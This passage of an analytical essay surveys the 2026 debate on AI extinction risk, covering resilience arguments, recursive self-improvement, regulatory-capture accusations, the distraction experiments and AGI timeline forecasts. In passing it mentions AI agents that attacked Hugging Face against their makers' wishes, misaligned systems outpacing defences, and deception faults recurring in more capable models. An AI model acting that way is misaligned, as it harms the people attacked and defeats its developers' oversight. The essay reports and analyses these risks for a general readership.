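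The history of computer security supports the paper's argument. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. For years anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws far faster than unaided people can, and defenders have made good use of them. The paper acknowledges that such transitions hurt. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

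Some of their proposals, such as better warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Others might backfire. Releasing powerful models openly would reduce the dominance of a few companies, but the 2025 essay acknowledges that it might make a superintelligence harder to control. The essay recommends proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course may not be possible, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

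Governments have been slow to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this on the need for many agencies and institutions to act together, whereas a president alone can restrict a few companies. Some private money is available. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes plans to support protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and security for organisations that cannot afford their own. But Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that people have detailed plans for building and aligning AI but few for preparing society to absorb it.

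### What had changed by November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position and announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL. They charted responses to AI by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. AI executives score high on the first and low on the second. So do some of their fiercest critics, who also assume that superintelligence would overcome the obstacles. Defenders of existing professions and procedures do the reverse. The three researchers think the quadrant that takes both seriously is neglected.

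Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects society, and they want resilience to remain at the centre of policy. Their view has changed most on AI that improves AI. In 2025 they said that the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects, though they granted that recursive self-improvement might be possible. By November 2026, measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement was first on their research agenda. They expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and called for "dramatic institutional change".

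They had also become more critical of people who use the obstacles to protect the status quo. When told that AI will not cure diseases soon because clinical trials take years, they want to ask how trials could become faster. That is sensible, but it somewhat weakens their forecast. They expect gradual change because of the obstacles, and the more of them reformers remove, the faster change could come.

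### Doubts about the route

Other scientists have argued that today's methods do not lead to superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, proposed in 2022 that a machine needs an internal model of how the world works to predict the results of its actions. He argued that language models could not reach superintelligence by predicting text. In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that fears of AI threatening humanity were nonsense, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company based on his approach.

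Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shared LeCun's doubts about language models but worried much more than LeCun did about how people would use them. He wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and should be combined with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules like those of logic. Yet he signed the 2023 pause letter and urged the US Senate to create an agency to oversee AI.

Both men took these positions before AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026. Those results make it hard to argue that progress had stalled. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's main point, because a system can prove a theorem without knowing how to act in the physical world.

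### A system that does not wait for adoption

The argument from slow adoption applies to technology that people choose to use. It does not cover misuse, because a hacker does not have to retrain a workforce before attacking a hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and say their case on misuse rests on the balance between attackers and defenders. The argument also should not cover an AI that acts against its makers' wishes, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone there to adopt them.

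In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI is changing jobs slowly. He is far more worried than they are about its dangers, partly because even AI's developers do not know what risks will emerge. Forecasts about jobs and safety depend on different facts, so someone can be right about jobs and wrong about safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defences against human attackers would also help against a misaligned system. That is plausible for today's systems, but the defences might not hold against a future system that was much better than people at finding gaps in them. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that governments have been slow to build these defences. Their optimism about misalignment rests almost entirely on resilience, and the 40 years that factories took to electrify have little bearing on it.

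### AI that does AI research

AI research lacks most of the obstacles that, on this account, slow change. Researchers run experiments on computers, mistakes seldom hurt anyone, and the people who build the tools also use them. In May, Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). That is very fast adoption, though at one unusual company.

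For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' human authors reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents had read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after poor tests and stuck with weak ones. When their own reviewing tools found faults, they added caveats instead of changing direction.

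Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, which newer models have since replaced. But another test had a similar result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as useful as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

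Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is already speeding up research but does not expect a sudden takeoff, and Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is also sceptical of one. Self-improvement can be real without causing an explosion. In a simple model, each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement *r* times as large. If the first improvement has size 1, the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1 and grows without limit otherwise. With an *r* of 0.2, self-improvement would add only 25% to the progress that would have happened anyway, and with an *r* of 0.5 it would double that progress. But *r* could rise as AI takes over more of the work.

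METR's findings suggest that AI's contribution is already large. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. The estimate can be right even if the agents' papers deserved rejection, because an AI that cannot direct research can still greatly speed up people who can.

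In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, because he thinks no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This argument is persuasive about jobs, but it does not cover a system that becomes dangerous while still in the laboratory.

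### What would count for or against them

Ordinary economic figures cannot show whether AI will change society gradually. Kapoor and Narayanan note that growth is average and American unemployment is below 5%, as they would expect. But Yudkowsky and Soares could expect the same figures until shortly before a catastrophe.

| Subject | Would support gradual change | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
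| Open-ended research | Reviewers who do not know the author keep rejecting AI's papers | They accept AI's papers as often as human researchers' |
| Pace of AI research | Gains from AI assistance level off | Each generation arrives faster without more staff or chips |
| Adoption | Hospitals and courts take many years to use new capabilities | Firms run mostly by AI displace established ones within a few years |
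| Forecasting and persuasion | AI stays about level with trained people | AI takes a clear and lasting lead |

The last row comes from the 2025 essay, which predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Recent results cast doubt on the forecasting prediction. AI systems took the top two places in a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in September 2026, although the platform's separate comparison of AI systems with professional forecasters that summer ended in a statistical tie.

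Accidents will be harder to interpret. If people contain an accident, Narayanan and Kapoor can treat it as a sign that ordinary defences work, while MIRI can treat it as a warning of what a stronger system would do. It would help to know whether faults that developers believe they have fixed come back in more capable models. If they do, there is less reason to trust that engineers can fix deception as they have fixed other problems.

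## The case that the warnings themselves do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of extinction speculative. Other critics go further and say the warnings are already doing damage. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power most advanced AI, and wants the industry to go "as fast as we can". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over her research on the dangers of language models, has spent years studying the harm existing systems do. They would agree about very little else, but in interviews less than two weeks apart in September and October 2026, both accused AI companies of using talk of doom to escape laws that already apply to them.

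### The optimists' complaint

Huang's first complaint was that the warnings discourage investment. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he said that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. TechSpot quotes him as saying that when 90% of the messages are pessimistic, people become too scared to make the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Huang thinks safety comes mainly from engineering, which costs money. He has compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. However, seat belts became standard in every new American car only after a federal rule required them in 1968.

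Funding figures give little sign that the warnings frightened investors. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, and reached $25.2 billion, according to an index cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025). Nvidia was worth $5.3 trillion in the month of Coxon's thread. Investors might have spent more without the warnings, or spent a larger share on safety, but the industry does not appear to be short of money.

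Huang became blunter after Coxon's thread. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he said of 2030, "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." He called the warnings irresponsible and "not grounded in science". He said much the same about Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% and called it "hurtful". Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess".

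Huang is right that no body of data yields a figure of 10%, but the same is true of 0%. He also chose an easy date to attack, 2030, and someone could agree with him about it and still fear 2036.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so an estimate of zero risk needs better evidence than an estimate of 10%. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. As a very crude upper limit for a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. He admits that this reasoning could forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large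 enough disaster, but replies that expert estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. His principle is a reason to investigate the danger, but a ban would need further argument.

Huang also told the interviewer Ezra Klein that alarmists may be scaring young people away from college, and that their "track record is horrible". The first worry is about forecasts of unemployment rather than extinction, since people avoid college because they expect no job. The second criticism has some merit. In 2019, for example, OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model for months for fear of misuse that mostly failed to appear. False alarms are a good reason to trust the people who raised them a little less. They are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because if a warning of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

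Accelerationists add that delay kills people. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that if people stop an AI from being built, the deaths it would have prevented are "a form of murder". Whether he is right to object to a delay depends on the size of the risk. On the generous assumptions used earlier, in which waiting halves the risk and a successful superintelligence ends all deaths at once, a 10% risk justifies a delay of about seven years. A 1% risk justifies only about eight months, because halving it would save an expected 41.5 million lives, about as many as die in that time. Someone who believes the risk is well below 1% should therefore expect even a short delay to cause more deaths than it prevents. But the warnings can cause these deaths only by delaying AI, and they had caused very little delay by December 2026.

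### Two versions of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators meant to restrain an industry come to serve it. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen compared AI safety campaigners to the Baptists who sincerely supported Prohibition, and some AI executives to the bootleggers who got rich from it. If governments require expensive licences, the biggest companies can pay for them, while start-ups and people who give their models away cannot.

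Huang and Gebru instead accuse AI companies of trying to escape existing laws. "They're actually not asking for more laws," Huang said of the leading companies. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang urged people to "read between the lines" to see this. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says that executives market unreliable systems as "all-knowing" and lobby to police themselves so that courts will not hold them liable under existing laws.

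The companies want strict rules that their smaller rivals cannot meet if Andreessen is right, or weak rules that take the place of lawsuits if Huang and Gebru are right. A company could want both advantages, for example through a costly licence that also protected it from lawsuits, but most proposals fit one explanation better than the other.

A California bill provided a test of Andreessen's version in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it cautious support after winning amendments. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If the big companies had wanted heavy regulation to protect them from competitors, most of them would probably have supported the bill. The compulsory wait that Amodei now proposes would also apply to the leading companies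 and help those behind them catch up. Tegmark's licences would suit large companies better, since proving a system safe would take a smaller share of their budgets.

Events in September 2026 partly supported Gebru's version. On the 29th, after three weeks of public alarm, Trump and the heads of the industry signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Huang, Amodei and Musk among the executives present. This was self-regulation, as Gebru had said. But the talk of extinction probably did not cause it, because Trump had called the danger a hoax and already opposed new rules. Voluntary standards also leave existing liability law in place. To prove the accusation, critics would need to find a company asking for immunity in exchange for following safety rules, and they could check a bill's text to see whether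 it had succeeded.

### The critics who want attention on present harm

*Nature*'s editors argued in June 2023 that the warnings attract investment, whereas Huang says they scare it away. Their editorial is the best-known case against the warnings from that side, and the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reprints its central passages. The editors' first objection was that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that executives and technologists from similar backgrounds dominate the conversation. They wanted governments to invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to those harms.

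The economics blog Marginal Revolution is generally unsympathetic to AI doomers, but its *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) criticizes *Nature*'s editors for dismissing the danger without engaging with the arguments for it. The criticism is fair. If there were a serious chance of extinction within a decade, it would be strange to ask people to stop discussing it because the discussion helped some companies.

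Some critics see no serious chance that the doomers' scenarios will happen. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in *The AI Con* that the evidence for these scenarios is thin or "even nonexistent". They call doomers and boosters two sides of one coin, since both expect AI to become autonomous and enormously powerful. Nine days after Coxon's thread, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) repeated that judgement in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* and added that policymakers "who should know better" are falling for Big Tech's own story. This account fits Amodei and Altman well but fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, because they want the companies to stop.

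Gebru sees the same salesmanship in OpenAI's use of mathematics. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she thinks the company uses difficult proofs to impress ordinary people with a superintelligence that does not exist, while rival firms rush to list on the stock market. The mathematical results are real, but a company can still mislead the public by implying that they prove more than they do.

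AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, makes a more careful version of the critics' case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). It says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because people then stop asking what kinds of AI they want and ask only how to align the kind that is coming. It also objects to a kind of calculation it associates with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. It argues that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs any wrong done to people now, such as a biased algorithm denying them work. A right to fair treatment can't be weighed against that result, because nobody knows what number to give it.

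This is a good objection to longtermists, but the fear of AI does not depend on counting future people. A 1% chance of killing the 8.3 billion people now alive amounts to 83 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die each year from all causes. The objection to false precision still holds, because the 1% would be somebody's judgement.

Loi and colleagues also describe a slower route to disaster, in which human rights violations could weaken democracies and leave them unable to cooperate against an existential threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) likewise argues that the harm AI does today can make other existential risks worse. If so, people who fear extinction have their own reasons to fight misinformation and the concentration of power, and the two camps have less to disagree about.

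Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has a moral complaint that would hold even if the warnings distracted nobody. In an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI already threatens or shapes the lives of low-wage workers, disabled people and others with little power. She argues that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then. She is surely right about anyone who does wait, but whether the warnings make people wait is a factual question.

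### What the distraction argument has to prove

Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the accusation as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has these four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
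- It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that, if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

They find little support for the first premise. Investment did soar, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and some of the money can pay for work on present problems. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they are prominent in other industries' policy debates too, and there they have usually played down dangers, as tobacco companies did. AI companies also talk about present problems. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called the company's biased and historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. In California, Newsom signed bills against deepfakes around the time he vetoed the bill on catastrophes.

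They also reject the second premise as stated, because attention is not fixed and concern about one danger can spread to others. But they grant that there may be trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to control a superintelligence, so a laboratory with one team would have to choose which problem to work on.

The analysis shows that critics have not proved their case, but it does not rule out distraction. A few counterexamples cannot show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The critics could also be right without all four effects occurring. Even if only legislators spent their limited time on future systems, people harmed by present ones could go without help. One of the paper's seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the pause letter and the October 2025 statement.

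### What happens when people read about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the distraction argument on individual readers. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses beforehand and balanced their samples for gender and political ideology. They ran the first study in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

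Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Respondents then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely that was within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

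The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
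| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
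| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, and in the first study it increased that concern. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

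The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which fits the distraction argument and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study had more participants and found a small rise instead. A calculation from its published figures puts the true effect there probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely among Americans. Hoes and Gilardi did not repeat the test in Britain. Their paper's title is firmer than its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release on the study, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones, which is about as much as the data support.

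Participants also read only a handful of headlines, which is little compared with the coverage in September 2026. Because the control group read nothing, the experiments can show whether a story about extinction pushes out worries that readers already have, but not what people fail to learn when a newspaper prints that story instead of one about a biased hiring system.

### Budgets, bills and front pages

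Distraction could still happen wherever money or time is limited. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Whether this took money from other work on AI depends on where it would have gone otherwise. Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism and also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so the money may well have gone to those causes instead. Public budgets are a better place to look for distraction. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its work towards the most serious dangers, though the government was also moving closer to an American administration that disliked such topics.

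AlgorithmWatch's example from law-making is a fellowship that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy. This shows that a funder gained access, but only one of the nine forums was about alignment and doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Some politicians also pursued nearer problems in September 2026, when Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman demanding answers about OpenAI's security failures, including the attack on Hugging Face. Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) quotes a post in which Gary Marcus welcomed the letter and said that constant talk of the end of the world "has made the situation worse". A fair test would compare the number of bills and hearings on present harms before and after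 the alarm, and between places where the alarm was stronger and weaker.

Editors also have limited space. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, was dismayed by how seldom journalists asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's beliefs came from. When Hinton told a BBC presenter that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", Ball writes, she could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." He blames this on the industry having set the terms of debate for years. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a journal's special issue, treats hype as part of the norms and working conditions of journalism. A survey of readers cannot detect that influence, because it affects which stories reach them.

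### What a motive can and cannot show

Huang found it odd that people would build something they called deadly, and concluded that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) similarly argues that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement should have shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. But a signatory could fear only later systems, or expect a rival to build dangerous systems anyway, though a greedy company could also use that expectation as an excuse.

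When a speaker does have a motive, a simple calculation shows how much it should matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some technology is deadly. An expert with nothing to gain would warn about it 90% of the time if it were deadly and 30% of the time if it were not. On hearing the warning, the listener should raise the estimate to 25%, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. A salesman who profits from fear would give the warning 90% of the time either way. His warning is not evidence either way, so the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall. A motive can make a person's testimony worthless as evidence, but it cannot make that testimony evidence for the opposite view, and it has no bearing on arguments that listeners can check for themselves.

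AI companies have reasons both to encourage public fear of AI and to avoid it. Fear makes their products sound powerful and may bring in investors and recruits, but it also invites bans, such as the one Sanders and Casar proposed. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. That would be odd for a company that wanted the public alarmed, unless, as Gebru suspects, companies like grand talk about superintelligence but dislike specific reports about their own faults. Amodei's warnings therefore deserve some weight, but less than the same warnings from someone with no financial stake in the outcome.

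Huang's interest is simpler. Nvidia sells more chips when the industry moves fast, so he would probably deny the danger whether or not it existed, and his 0% should barely change anyone's mind. When CBS asked why Americans should trust him, he said that Nvidia's success depends on customers using AI safely. That gives the company good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, which customers could blame on it, but it offers little assurance against extinction, which would leave no shareholders to hold the company to account. Loi and colleagues make the same point about AI companies. Huang has also suggested that some of the alarm serves to create business for the cybersecurity industry. Yet *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia itself launched a product in late September to stop AI agents from going rogue, and said it could have prevented the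 attack on Hugging Face. *AI Doomsday By 2030?* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Huang disagreed with Trump's word "hoax", which is to his credit, since agreeing with the president would have been easier.

Campaigners on both sides have interests too, though this doesn't refute their arguments. Fear of extinction brings MIRI and the Future of Life Institute donations, readers and invitations to speak. Price used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Bender and Hanna put their own book first in their recommended reading, and AlgorithmWatch competes with safety groups for officials' attention.

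In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, says that the heads of the AI companies are sincere when they say they risk losing control of the technology, despite many reasons to be cynical about them. Although MIRI wants to stop what those companies are doing, vouching for their leaders' sincerity can help its case, because its warning is more persuasive if the people building AI believe it.

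## How soon AGI may come

The heads of AI companies may sincerely believe that AGI is dangerous and still be wrong about when it will arrive. Forecasters rely on surveys of researchers, the judgement of well-placed individuals, measured trends, and results that surprised nearly everyone. Since 2022, all of this evidence has pointed to earlier dates. Forecasts still range from about 2027 to 2040 and beyond, partly because forecasters are not all predicting the same thing.

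### What researchers have said in surveys

In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie asked people at a London lecture series when machines would reach roughly human-level intelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most said it would take 50 years or more. They were right, since those 50 years ended in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Later surveys used stricter definitions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and the median answer gave even odds of this by around 2040 to 2050. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used a still stricter definition, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Answers to that kind of question hardly changed between 2016 and 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports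 even odds by 2058 in a 2016 survey and by 2060 in a 2019 survey. Researchers who answered both surveys moved to a later date, from 2062 to 2076.

In the largest survey, conducted in autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at six leading AI venues when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those they contacted. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach a given level, while others gave the chance by a given year, because earlier surveys had shown that the two wordings produce different answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which yielded a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

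Respondents to the same survey gave even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two dates should be close, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Most respondents probably had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording of the questions.

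In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of several hundred experts. Before seeing how AI developed in 2026, the experts gave, on average, about a 23% chance to the institute's fastest scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

### Four forecasts from the autumn of 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, used the least demanding definition of AGI. His "Minimal AGI" is a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. On 25 November he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

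His co-founder Hassabis sets a much higher standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost every human would fail that test. Even so, *The Free Press Journal* article *'It's Soon'* reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

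The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the better-known sceptics of short timelines. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

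Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Legg and Erdil could both be right, because a machine could have ordinary human abilities in 2027 and still be unable to take over every job until 2040.

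### What METR measures

The most closely watched trend comes from METR, the non-profit that Joe Benton joined in September. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve showing how their success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the curve puts the model's success rate at 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

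In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour, and METR reported that it had been doubling every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year, to 270 hours. A full working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the current horizon. The horizon would reach that length after 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, in autumn 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about 90 hours after a year and 2,000 hours after 44 months, in summer 2030.

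*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in the starting point would move the 2028 date by only about four months.

It is less clear whether the pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, had already found growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

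### Why a long time horizon is not AGI

In May, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could then complete tasks of about 16 hours half the time, but it reached 80% success only on tasks of about four hours. Both numbers fit a simple curve where the chance of success is *H* ÷ (*H* + *t*), with *H* the 50% horizon and *t* the length of the task. If that curve also describes the newer models, one with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Its horizon would have to double 6.6 more times, which would take two more years at the recent pace, before it could do 27-hour tasks with 99% reliability. METR has not measured 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, so these 99% estimates extrapolate well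 beyond the data.

Letting an AI model retry the tasks it fails helps only in part. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about two hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. An employer could not replace its engineers with a model that always failed at a third of their work.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer must be able to score them automatically, and that they rarely involve other people, scarce resources, or mistakes that ruin everything. He also thinks the sample of humans is too small and too closely connected to METR. METR acknowledges most of the differences from real work. Its human testers are also new to each task, as a new freelancer would be. Wiblin guesses in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that someone who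 already knew the software might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. That would set the trend back by 3.3 doublings, or a year.

Companies can train models most easily on tasks with answers a computer can check, so one would expect those abilities to improve faster than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, but those three mostly covered programming and mathematics. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

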